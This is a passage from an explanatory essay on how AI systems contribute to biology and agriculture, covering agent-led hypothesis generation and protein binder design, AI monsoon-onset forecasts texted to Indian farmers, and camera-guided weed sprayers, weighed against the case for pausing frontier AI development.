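Google described its AI co-scientist in February 2025, and the system led to a similar dispute. It is a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0, then a frontier model. A scientist types in a research goal. One agent drafts hypotheses from the literature, another looks for flaws, and a third holds debates about pairs of hypotheses to decide which is better. Other agents combine and improve the winners, and the cycle repeats.

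The system ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*(A) and *R*(B), the chance that A wins a debate is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) ÷ 400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. But Gemini judges the debates, so a high rating shows only that Gemini finds a hypothesis convincing. Google reported that higher ratings went with more correct answers on a set of difficult science questions, which is reassuring, but a new hypothesis still needs an experiment.

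José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent about a decade studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His group had found, but not yet published, that the pieces attach themselves to tails taken from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. He gave the co-scientist the question, and two days later that answer was at the top of its list. However, the group had already published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA take virus tails, so the remaining step required much less than ten years of work.

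The co-scientist's drug suggestions are more useful evidence, because people tested them afterwards. Some of the existing drugs it proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. At Stanford, Gary Peltz tested drugs against scarring in small clumps of human liver tissue. Two of the three types the system suggested reduced the scarring, while neither of the two drugs he picked himself did. That is encouraging but could easily be luck. If exactly two of five drugs work, a random three of them will include both 30% of the time.

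Robin, which the non-profit FutureHouse announced in May 2025, carried out more of the research cycle. FutureHouse asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which the cells that support the retina die. Robin searched the literature, proposed helping these cells to clear debris, and suggested a laboratory test and a list of drugs. People did the laboratory work. Robin analysed the results, recommended a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and proposed ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased the clearing of debris about 7.5 times in cells in a dish. The project took around ten weeks.

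Researchers had tried drugs of this type on the retina before, so the idea was not very new, and tests on cells in a dish cannot show whether patients will keep their sight. But Robin did choose each next step based on the last result, which is what Amodei's virtual biologist is supposed to do. It ran on commercial language models from early 2025. Like the co-scientist's results, Robin's depended on models that were at the frontier at the time, but a laboratory repeating the work now could use cheaper ones.

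In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, used robots for most of the lab work as well. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins without living cells, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost had fallen by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. The task suits AI unusually well because each experiment is quick and its result is a number. A narrow optimisation program can also search for better mixtures in this way.

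### Designing proteins

The results with the best laboratory confirmation are in protein design. A *binder* is a small protein built to attach tightly to a target, which is how many drugs work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving the company's models 15 targets to design binders for. Two came from recent competitions, so that Claude could not recall an earlier success, and Claude had to check that all its designs were original. More than 20% of the designs worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets and that protein engineers have typically needed months for each one.

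The same company's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes a test on a neglected medical problem. Scorpions sting at least 1.2 million people a year and kill more than 3,250, mostly children who live far from good medical care. Manufacturers make antivenom by injecting horses or other animals with venom and collecting the antibodies, which can take months. With one prompt and four follow-ups, an internal research version of Claude designed binders for five toxins from scorpions in Latin America, North Africa and the Middle East.

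InternetUA's *Шанс на порятунок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an attempt to design antivenom proteins with Claude. In 64 hours Claude generated 318,484 candidates and chose 180 for the laboratory, and researchers used the model to add another 31. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested all 211. A design passed only if it bound stably to its toxin in both laboratories, bound strongly enough, and did not stick to an unrelated human protein. Seventeen designs (8%) passed, seven of them for a single Mexican toxin. All the designs meant to block several toxins at once failed, which matters because venom is a mixture and an antivenom has to deal with all of it. The proteins that passed must still be shown to neutralise venom in animals and then in people.

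### General models and narrow tools

Claude relied on specialized tools, rather than its own reasoning, to work out the shapes of these proteins. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Anthropic gave it access to established open-source tools, including RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, for the 15-target test. RFdiffusion starts with a random cloud of points and gradually turns it into the backbone of a protein that fits the target. ProteinMPNN then chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone. A structure predictor like AlphaFold checks whether the protein is likely to fold and bind as planned. Claude is one of the largest models in the world, but it was in effect operating a very small one, since ProteinMPNN has fewer than two million parameters.

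Claude chose where on each target to bind, which tools to run and which candidates to keep. It had a protocol of about 16,000 words from Anthropic and up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Using all those hours within the 48-hour limit would take about 260 chips running at once. Renting them at $2 to $4 per chip per hour would cost $25,000 to $50,000.

These results therefore depend on frontier models in a different way from a chatbot's answers. The narrow tools are essential, and protein engineers were using them before agents could. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, a narrow system, made binders for seven of eight targets in 2024 without an agent in charge. The frontier model does work that would otherwise take an engineer's time. A large company can pay an engineer to work on a target it cares about, so a pause would delay that work by a few months. There may be no engineer to work on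 a scorpion toxin, so without the agent there might be no drug candidate.

Better tools can also do more for an agent than a better model. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* describes researchers who asked several agents to collect virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to almost 100% when the researchers added a simple program that fetches the sequences according to fixed rules. Such a program would be just as useful to a scientist during a pause.

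Biomni, an agent from Stanford, takes this approach much further by combining hundreds of biological tools and databases. Its users sometimes have to supply expertise as well. Anthropic's *Accelerating scientific research* reports that Claude diagnosed rare diseases quite differently from a clinician until the team interviewed an expert and wrote down the method step by step. But *A Research Agent for All Biology* notes that Biomni's makers can also improve its reasoning by replacing its language model with a stronger one. A pause would remove that source of improvement, but not improvements from tools, databases and expertise.

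Frontier models also help build narrow systems, which is the clearest form of indirect dependence. In September 2025 Google described a system in which Gemini repeatedly rewrites a scientific program and keeps the versions that score best on a test. The system produced 40 new methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made ones on a public leaderboard. It also wrote 14 models that forecast American COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the official combined forecast. Anyone can run the finished programs without Gemini. A pause would leave them in use but might slow the development of new ones.

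Many laboratories use general-purpose models in this more modest way. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune, in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible". He said Anthropic has a different aim, which is to build AI into scientists' daily work. This might save time in thousands of projects without producing a famous discovery, and the time saved would be very hard to measure.

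### The case that intelligence is not the limit

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that a lack of intelligence is not what holds back cures. She has run clinical trials and directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence. When her father developed the oesophageal cancer that killed him, about 20% of patients survived for five years. Fourteen years later, 21.9% did.

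She argues that AI does best where the rules are complete, the goal is clear and feedback is instant, as in chess. In medicine, information is incomplete and results may take years, and researchers cannot study a disease faster than it develops in a human body. She also points out that, by some estimates, the doubling time of medical knowledge fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, but cancer deaths and drug approvals changed little. The world already has more brilliant scientists than it has jobs for, so she sees no reason to expect a data centre full of artificial scientists to succeed.

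Some of this evidence is weak. The doubling time measures how much researchers publish, and having more papers than humans can read is a reason to use AI to read them. The American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. The FDA approved about 50 new drugs in 2024, roughly twice as many as in a typical year of the late 2000s. A surplus of scientists is also compatible with Amodei's claim, which is about the few who make the big discoveries. In *F Cancer*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus agrees with much of the essay, but not all of it.

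Her argument about incentives is stronger. In a summary of the essay, Javorsky describes American healthcare as a coordination failure, in which hospitals, insurers and companies can all see the system breaking down but none can fix it alone. Biotech companies struggle to raise money while investors pour it into AI. She compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The institute's budget is 1.3% of that amount. Investors who stopped building data centres would not necessarily fund cancer research instead, but the comparison does show how little money goes to experiments.

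She wants investment in targeted medical AI systems for finding drugs, predicting side effects and running trials more efficiently, and she thinks current AI can already do much of this.

Biologists who build AI models often prioritize data. Jacob Kimmel, a co-founder of the American company NewLimit, looks for sets of proteins that could make old cells work like young ones. These proteins switch genes on and off, and humans have roughly 1,600 of them, so there are about 270 billion possible sets of four. No published archive records what most of these sets do, so an agent cannot find out by reading. NewLimit has to put sets into cells, measure the effects and train models on the results to help it choose the next sets to try. A more capable agent might choose better sets, but somebody would still have to generate the data.

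### Amodei's answer

Amodei agrees with much of this about the short run. He names data, the speed of the physical world and complexity as the main obstacles in biology, and describes protein data he once collected as noisy and incomplete. He disagrees with Javorsky about the long run, where he expects intelligence to provide ways around the other limits, even if they never disappear. Researchers short of data can invent an instrument that collects more. If animal experiments are slow, they may find a way to learn the same thing from cells. AI might also help to design a clinical trial system with less bureaucracy.

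This has happened before, when clever people invented sequencing machines and removed the shortage that had held up Mojica. But developing the machines took decades and a great deal of money, and none of the agents described here has yet invented a measuring tool that other laboratories have adopted. The best evidence for Amodei's view is the trend. In early 2025 Robin relied on people to carry out its experiments, and by late 2026 agents could search a vast database for a day without help and design proteins that outside laboratories confirmed. If that progress continues, agents may take on harder parts of the work, and those gains would depend directly on models that a pause would stop.

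Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. One critic, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, complains that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years. Amodei addresses this in a footnote to his essay, arguing that AI will probably build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence fall. If he is right, the case for racing to build more capable AI is weaker, since each increase in ability would bring less medical benefit than the one before.

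In August 2026 Amodei acknowledged that AI had not yet delivered the big promises. His forecast could still be right, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives, and in 2024 he thought that could happen as early as 2026. But without those results, the evidence for a tenfold speed-up is still indirect, and it will be years before cures can confirm or refute it.

Anthropic has begun its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases, announced in June 2026. R&D World noted that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads the company's biology work, did not say what it would do with any promising candidates. An ordinary drug company would take them into clinical trials, but neglected diseases mostly affect people who cannot pay much for medicine, so somebody else will have to fund the trials, however good the agents become at finding drugs.

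## Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In the summer of 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture texted 38 million farmers in 13 states a weekly forecast of when the monsoon rains would start in their area. Two narrow AI weather models supplied the core of the forecast. Once made, a forecast costs almost nothing to send to one more person, whereas every new drug needs trials that somebody has to pay for.

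### Why the start of the rains matters

Much of India's farmland depends on a single rainy season of about four months. Farmers who sow after the first heavy showers risk a *false onset*, in which the rain stops again and the seedlings die, but waiting to be sure uses up part of the growing season. The monsoon's start date also affects what to plant, because an early monsoon suits cotton and other cash crops, while a late one favours cheaper staples.

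Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, compared the date the rains started with crop yields across Indian districts from 1997 to 2022. When the rains came about a week and a half late, rice yields fell by 1% to 1.7% and cotton yields by 2.6% to 4.3%. A three-week delay would reduce yields by about twice as much. The losses were almost the same when the researchers allowed for total rainfall, so the date itself matters.

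Official forecasts gave farmers little help in judging when the rains would start locally. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) predicts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but that date is a poor guide to when the rains will start elsewhere. IMD also forecasts the monsoon's progress over the next one to three days, which is too late for anyone choosing a crop or borrowing money for seed.

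### How an AI weather model learns

A conventional weather model simulates the physics of the atmosphere. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the date being forecast. This takes a supercomputer, which many poorer countries do not have.

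An AI weather model learns from past weather instead. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over several decades that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physics model. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, give the general recipe. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, *x*(*t*), and predicts the state a short time later, often six hours. Training adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to make this error as small as possible:

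error = ‖*x*(*t* + 6 hours) − *N*(*x*(*t*), *θ*)‖

Here *N* is the network, and the bars stand for the overall size of the difference across the globe. To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own prediction as the next input. A 35-day forecast takes 140 six-hour steps, and small errors build up.

A language model works in a similar loop, predicting the next piece of text and adding it to its input. Some weather models also use attention, the technique behind language models. But a weather model takes in and produces only quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at points on a grid. It cannot process a farmer's question, so a chatbot that passes on forecasts also needs a language model.

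The Indian programme used two models of different types. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learned almost entirely from data, and was trained on the weather from 1979 to 2022 at points about 28 kilometres apart. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that calculates large air movements with physics equations and uses neural networks for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. Its grid points are about 300 kilometres apart, and it learned rainfall from satellite measurements because ERA5's rainfall is unreliable in the tropics.

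### The size of the models

AI weather models are small compared with frontier language models. The compute figures below are rough upper limits that assume the chips ran at full speed throughout the main training run.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (2023) | Google DeepMind | 37 million | 2 × 10²² |
| AIFS (2025) | ECMWF | about 250 million | 1 × 10²² |
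| Aurora (2024) | Microsoft | 1.3 billion | 1.5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, for comparison (2020) | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |

NeuralGCM's networks are smaller than GraphCast's because it uses physics equations for much of the calculation. Aurora has about 35 times as many parameters as GraphCast but took no more computing to train. Microsoft trained it on many kinds of weather and climate data so that others could adapt it to new tasks. Its original version does not predict rainfall, so it could not have produced the monsoon forecasts.

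These models also need little computing power to run. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, while a physics model can take hours on a supercomputer. NeuralGCM can run on a single laptop, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, the University of Chicago group that chose the models for India. One exception is GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, which takes about 100 times as much computing as the other AI models.

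### Testing the models on the monsoon

Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and ECMWF's leading physics model, IFS. They defined the start of the rains, or *onset*, as the first day of the first five-day wet spell that brought as much rain as is typical for the place. They counted only spells after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala. They compared the forecasts with readings from IMD's rain gauges, mostly in central India. The baseline was the average onset date in past years, which many farmers roughly know.

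For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models were about two days closer than the baseline to the monsoon's actual start date. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most did about as well as the baseline or worse, although a few stayed useful for about three weeks. The researchers could not rank the models, because the monsoon starts only once a year and the main test covered just six years.

The AI models did not clearly beat IFS, the physics model. Over 30 days, IFS did better than NeuralGCM on one measure of probability forecasts and worse on another. But the AI models took less computing power to test and run. The team could rerun most of them on the weather of 1965 to 1978, which came before most of their training data. India has rain records from those years, so this added 14 monsoons to the test. IFS's comparable reruns went back only to 2004.

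A finer grid did not guarantee a better monsoon forecast either. GraphCast's grid points are about a tenth as far apart as NeuralGCM's, but beyond 15 days it was the only model whose errors and false alarms were worse than the baseline's in every period. The team also ruled out a Chinese model, FuXi, because it sometimes predicted no onset all summer, and GenCast because it cost too much to test over many years. That left AIFS and NeuralGCM.

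### From two models to a text message

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two models alone were not good enough to send out. Beating the average date of past onsets is too easy a test, because farmers also know whether the rains have started. In one area of south-central India, the rains start in the week after 26 June in only 9% of years. But farmers are still waiting for them on 26 June in only about 21% of years, so in those years the chance that the rains start that week is 9% ÷ 21%, or about 42%.

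The team built a statistical model that makes this correction every week, using 124 years of IMD rain-gauge records. For forecasts more than a week ahead, it matched or beat NeuralGCM on some measures, even after the team had corrected NeuralGCM's overconfident forecasts. A farmer who relied only on the AI model could have been worse informed than one who watched the sky and remembered past years.

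The final forecast combined all three sources in a standard regression with only about 150 adjustable numbers. For each of the next four weeks, it used the chance of onset from the rain-gauge records and the wettest five days and driest ten days that each AI model predicted. It gave a predicted wet spell less weight at times of year when dry weather often follows, because the farmers' definition of onset excludes any wet spell followed by a ten-day dry spell within a month. For an onset two weeks away, a model would have to predict rainfall 45 days ahead to check for that dry spell directly, and no current model can.

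The team evaluated the result with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower is better. One week ahead, the combined forecast's score was about 15% better than the rain-gauge model's and 25% better than the plain average's. The advantage was smaller for forecasts further ahead but lasted up to four weeks. On the older years, 1965 to 1978, the gains over the rain-gauge model were smaller and lasted up to three weeks. The researchers evaluated their own forecast, but they published each 2025 forecast as they made it, so nobody could improve the record afterwards.

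They sent farmers probabilities rather than a yes or no, because farmers differ in what they can afford to lose. Suppose that sowing now earns a farmer an extra *G* if the rain continues and costs *L* if it stops. Sowing now is worthwhile on average if the chance of a dry spell is below

*G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

A farmer who would gain $40 by sowing now, but lose $100 if a dry spell followed, should sow only if the chance of a dry spell is below 29%. For a neighbour who would lose only $50, perhaps because of cheaper seed, the limit is 44%. If the chance is 35%, the first farmer should wait and the second should sow, so the same advice would be wrong for one of them.

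Precision Development, a non-profit that helped run the programme, says the partners also tested the wording of the messages. According to its account in *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, it had taken part in a smaller trial run in 2024, when 8.6 million farmers in five states received IMD's forecast of the season's total rainfall by text.

### The 2025 season

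The monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May 2025, eight days early, but stopped moving north on 29 May for more than two weeks. Farmers who expected early rain everywhere because it had come early in the south would have sown too soon. Forecasts from AIFS and NeuralGCM, both started from the weather of 20 May, had predicted the pause.

The combined forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than the plain average's that year, partly because the average did unusually badly. The combined forecast was about as accurate as in a typical year. The result covers only one season.

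But the messages started too late for some areas. The team had prepared forecasts for 32 areas, each about 200 kilometres across. The monsoon had already passed the four southernmost areas when the messages began, and in seven of the other 28 the rains had started, by the farmers' definition, before the first text went out.

The University of Chicago economist Michael Kremer, who co-founded Precision Development, estimates that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. The return could be that high because texts cost very little. Assuming a price of a quarter of a cent each, eight weekly texts would cost 2 cents a farmer, so an average gain of $2 would be a hundredfold return, before counting the cost of making the forecasts. The estimate rests on earlier research, because the number of texts sent does not measure how many people read them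 or changed their plans.

### The 2026 season

In May 2026 IMD launched its own AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival (Mukherjee 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The forecasts combine physics models with AI and cover each *block*, a subdivision of a district. According to Outlook Business, IMD updates them every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead and shares them with farmers through the agriculture ministry's digital systems. At the launch, a minister said the forecasts were typically off by about four days.

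The season was a hard test. IMD's separate forecast for Kerala, issued in mid-May, gave 26 May as the arrival date, with a four-day margin of error. The rains came about five days after that margin ended, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). Rain was still scarce on 24 June, when Srivastava's *43% Less Rain* (2026) reported that rainfall was 43% below normal and that 315 districts were vulnerable. By early July farmers had sown about a fifth less land than a year before, but rain and sowing then picked up, according to *Kharif 2026* (2026), a blog post by Cropin, a company that sells weather and crop data.

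Nobody appears to have published an assessment of how well the AI forecasts did in 2026. The missed Kerala date isn't enough to judge them by, because IMD forecasts that date separately and it is a poor guide to the rest of the country. The Chicago team planned to archive its 2026 forecasts publicly as it made them, as in 2025, which would let other researchers check them against rain gauges.

### The Telangana trial

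The best evidence that onset forecasts help farmers comes from a randomised trial that Burlig and colleagues ran in the southern state of Telangana in 2022. They assigned 100 villages to receive a forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon and 100 to receive nothing, and followed about 1,240 households.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany produced the forecast with a statistical method, not an AI weather model. The method is based on early signs of the monsoon in climate data from the preceding months. It predicted the start date about 40 days ahead, much earlier than the AI forecasts of 2025. In tests on 50 past years, the predicted date was within a week of the actual one in 37. In 2022 the method correctly predicted an average monsoon, starting between 11 and 19 June.

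Before giving out the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to place ten beans on a calendar to show when the rains were likely to come. Some farmers expected them four weeks earlier than others did. The forecast brought farmers' expectations 26% closer to the true date. Its effect on their plans depended on what they had expected, so the researchers divided them into thirds and compared each third with similar farmers in the villages without a forecast:

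| What farmers had expected | Land cultivated | Share growing a cash crop | Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | −22% | +2 points | −9% | −$401 |
| Average monsoon | −3% | +5 points | −4% | −$119 |
| Late monsoon | +21% | +17 points | +31% | −$65 |

Farmers who learned that the season would be worse than they had expected planted less, and those who learned that it would be better planted more. Most of the individual figures, including all three for profit, could be due to chance, but the differences between these two groups in land, cash crops and spending are probably not. Insurance led farmers who expected an early monsoon to invest more, whereas the forecast would have given them reason to invest less.

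Profits were disappointing, particularly for the farmers who planted more. Floods hit many of the villages in July, and farmers who had planted more had more to lose. Among farmers who reported no flood losses, those who had expected a late monsoon harvested 57% more with the forecast. Their profits rose by about $500, though that increase could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

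Among all the farmers who received the forecast, food consumption was 7% higher, worth about 87 cents per person each month, and a combined index of economic well-being rose slightly. Both results are only just statistically significant, and the food result is not significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes the researchers examined. The trial gives good evidence that farmers act on a forecast they trust, but weaker evidence that they end up better off.

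Aitken and colleagues think forecasts should be judged by how many farmers change their decisions, not by profit. A farmer who buys drought-resistant seed because of a forecast may earn less if the rains turn out well, just as people who insure their houses lose money in years without a fire. A single season shows only one of the possible outcomes. Their measure is reasonable if the forecast is reliable and farmers understand it. But a bad forecast from a trusted source would change decisions too, so the count means little without the accuracy tests.

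The Telangana results may not carry over fully to the text messages. Research staff visited the farmers with a respected crop research institute and showed them the forecast's past record. The researchers also chose villages with little irrigation, where the monsoon's start date matters most. A farmer who learns the date 40 days ahead can still change crops, but many who got a text in 2025 had already bought their seed.

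### What a better model would add

Better weather models could help most by looking further ahead. Forecasts of rain on a particular day are of little use beyond about two weeks, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow over time. The start of the monsoon is easier to predict than a single storm because it is a shift in winds and rain across a whole continent. It also depends on things that change slowly, such as distant ocean temperatures and snow cover. Current AI models represent these badly or not at all, and Masiwal and colleagues see room for improvement there. A model that could match the Potsdam method's 40 days' notice for every part of India would help farmers much more than one that was slightly more accurate a week ahead.

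Local calibration has already improved forecasts by roughly as much as better models do. For forecasts one week ahead, adding AIFS and the rain-gauge records to a corrected NeuralGCM raised its score by about 7 percentage points. Aitken and colleagues say this is roughly comparable to the improvement in rainfall forecasts from a major upgrade of the main American ensemble model, though they caution that the comparison is indirect. The method should also work in countries with shorter records, such as those in East Africa, since the combined forecast was nearly as good when the team used fewer years of rain data.

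None of this work needed a general-purpose model. It depends indirectly on frontier companies, but only to a modest extent, because Google built NeuralGCM but ECMWF, which European governments fund, built AIFS. Both have published their models for anyone to download, so the models would remain available during a pause on frontier training. The training runs in the table were far smaller than GPT-3's, so a limit based on computing power would be unlikely to stop the development of successors to these models. Coding agents might speed up the search for better combinations of models, but each new monsoon adds only one more onset for testing them.

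Some of the remaining problems are outside forecasting. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes small farmers in 2026 with a shrinking window for sowing, little irrigation and poor local advice. A farmer who cannot water a field or borrow money for a second batch of seed has few ways to use even a perfect forecast. In the seven areas where the rains arrived before the first text message in 2025, the ministry could have fixed the problem simply by starting to send messages earlier.

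## Weed-spraying machines and crop disease apps

A monsoon forecast gives every farmer in an area the same information, but weeds and plant diseases vary from one square metre to the next, so finding them requires looking at the plants. See & Spray, from the American machinery company John Deere, photographs a field as it drives and sprays herbicide only where it finds weeds. PlantVillage Nuru, a free phone app from Pennsylvania State University and its partners, recognises disease on cassava leaves. Both use narrow image networks like those used to analyse mammograms. The networks run on the sprayer or the phone, with no connection to a large model.

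### From image to nozzle

Farmers usually *broadcast* herbicide, spraying the whole field, although weeds tend to grow in patches. On bare soil, a machine can save herbicide by spraying only what is green, and such machines have existed for decades. In a growing crop, the machine must also distinguish the weeds from the crop.

Deere's system came from Blue River Technology, a Californian company it bought in 2017. Cameras sit along the boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Commercial Sprayer Efficiency for Application Success on Targeted Weeds* that a neural network estimates the probability that each pixel in an image shows a weed, the crop or neither. If the probability of a weed is above a set threshold, the software treats that spot as a weed. It then calculates the spot's position relative to the boom and opens the valve of every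 nozzle whose droplets can reach it.

All this has to happen in a fraction of a second. John Deere (2025) says the system scans more than 2,500 square feet (about 230 square metres) a second at up to 15 miles an hour, which is 6.7 metres a second. Suppose a camera photographs a weed one metre before the spray would reach it. The machine then has 1 ÷ 6.7 = 0.15 seconds to process the picture, open the valves and let the droplets fall. *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2024) describes nozzles that point backwards to gain a little more time. If a nozzle is 60 centimetres above the weeds, tilting it 30 degrees moves the spray back by about 35 centimetres, which adds another 0.05 seconds. Sending the picture to a data centre and waiting for an answer could take all of that time, and many fields have a poor signal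 or none.

In 2020 Blue River's engineers described running a convolutional network on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Xavier, a palm-sized computer that can do up to 32 trillion operations a second. Deere has not published how many parameters its current networks have or how many images it trained them on, but standard networks that classify every pixel have tens of millions of parameters. Deere uses a different network for each crop. AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) reports that the next version, for model year 2027, has sharper cameras, faster processors and networks for more crops, including wheat, barley and sugar beet.

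### How much herbicide it saves

Deere's figures for its customers are higher than those from the small-plot trials that Avent and colleagues ran in Arkansas and Mississippi:

| | Area | Herbicide saved |
|---|---|---|
| Deere's customers, 2024 | over 1 million acres | 59% |
| Deere's customers, 2025 | over 5 million acres | nearly 50% |
| Deere's customers, 2026, up to August | "significantly more" than in 2025 | more than 50% |
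| Trials in 2021–22, first spray on the growing crop | small plots | 28% |
| Trials in 2021–22, second spray | small plots | 37% |

The 2024 figures come from John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) and the latest from Deere & Co.'s *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), which included no total for the 2026 season. Deere also says its customers saved nearly 31 million gallons of herbicide mix in 2025, but most of that mix is water. The 2025 percentage covers only *non-residual* herbicides, which kill weeds that have already sprouted. Most farmers also need residual herbicides, which stay in the soil and stop new weeds from sprouting. Avent and colleagues advise spraying these over the whole field, so farmers save a smaller percentage on their total herbicide bill.

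In the trials, targeted spraying controlled weeds almost as well as broadcast spraying, and both methods achieved at least 98% control by the end of the season. At the second spray, weeds covered less than 2% of the ground in the targeted plots, but the machine sprayed about 64% of it. Each weed sets off several nozzles, and each nozzle sprays a wide fan. Nozzles with a narrower fan sprayed less ground for the same weed cover. A more accurate network could do little to reduce the sprayed area, because the machine was already detecting weeds on far less ground than it sprayed.

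The saving also depends on how weedy the field is. Kansas State University's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* advises farmers to apply a strong residual herbicide first, so the cameras find fewer weeds. The University of Arkansas System Division of Agriculture's *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* reports that, with proper use, the machine halved the herbicide sprayed on emerged weeds in a three-year trial, close to Deere's figure.

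In 2025, Deere's software fee was $5 for each acre of growing crop that the machine left unsprayed, and $1 for fallow land. If a farmer spends $20 an acre on non-residual herbicide for 1,000 acres of soybeans and the machine leaves half the land unsprayed, the farmer gains 500 × ($20 − $5) = $7,500. At the 28% measured in the trials, the gain is $4,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the equipment. Montana State University's *Targeted Herbicide Applications in Montana Fallow Fields* tells farmers to compare that cost with the expected savings before they buy.

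Higher yields would be worth more to the farmer than the herbicide saved. Herbicide can injure the crop as well as the weeds, so spraying less of it might raise yields. Deere paid universities and other outside researchers to test this in seven states, and reports an average gain of 2 bushels of soybeans an acre. At $10 a bushel, that would bring the same farmer $20,000. Avent and colleagues found no statistically significant gain. Their targeted plots yielded 95–96% as much as plots weeded by hand, and their broadcast plots 92%. That gap is roughly 2 bushels an acre, which is compatible with Deere's result, but with only four small trials it could have been due to chance. The injury to the crop was slight and appeared in only two of the four trials.

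### Missed weeds

Farmers can choose among five sensitivity levels, which change the machine's threshold for calling something a weed. To measure what each level misses, Avent and colleagues marked 7,971 weeds in five states in 2022, added blue dye to the herbicide and checked which plants had turned blue. The machine never missed a weed taller and wider than 25 centimetres. It had much more trouble detecting small weeds, especially Palmer amaranth and waterhemp, two fast-growing species that have become resistant to many herbicides. Of those that were 2.5 centimetres tall and wide, it sprayed 91% at the highest sensitivity, 73% at the medium level and 53% at the lowest.

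A missed Palmer amaranth seedling can become a serious problem because the weed can grow 29 centimetres in a week and one plant can produce up to 600,000 seeds. Farmers usually wait two weeks before spraying again, and the herbicide used in these trials works poorly on weeds taller than about 8 centimetres. A low sensitivity is still tempting because it saves more herbicide this year, while the harm from missed weeds comes later. The Soybean Research & Information Network's *Targeted spray technology tradeoffs and patterns* reports that researchers who studied 75 fields in Pennsylvania used the lowest setting on their machine and accepted that risk.

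A stronger network would probably catch more small weeds, and Deere has updated its networks since 2022. But Avent and colleagues also suggest changing the on-screen controls, which offer levels from "lowest" to "highest" without showing how large a weed each level is likely to catch. If farmers could enter the size of their weeds, the software could choose a threshold that would spray at least 90% of them.

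Deere and Blue River paid for the dye study, and Blue River employees co-wrote both papers. Researchers in Nebraska found that sprayers from Deere and another company, Greeneye Technology, both controlled 94–99% of Palmer amaranth, about the same as spraying the whole field. Researchers who tested a third system, ONE SMART SPRAY, concluded that farmers could benefit from some of the same herbicide programmes without any AI, according to the Weed Science Society of America's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026).

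### Nuru and cassava disease

Cassava is a staple food for hundreds of millions of people, many of them on small African farms. Two viral diseases, cassava mosaic disease and cassava brown streak disease, cause much of the damage to the crop in East Africa. Brown streak is harder to spot, because the leaves may look only slightly yellow while the edible roots rot underground.

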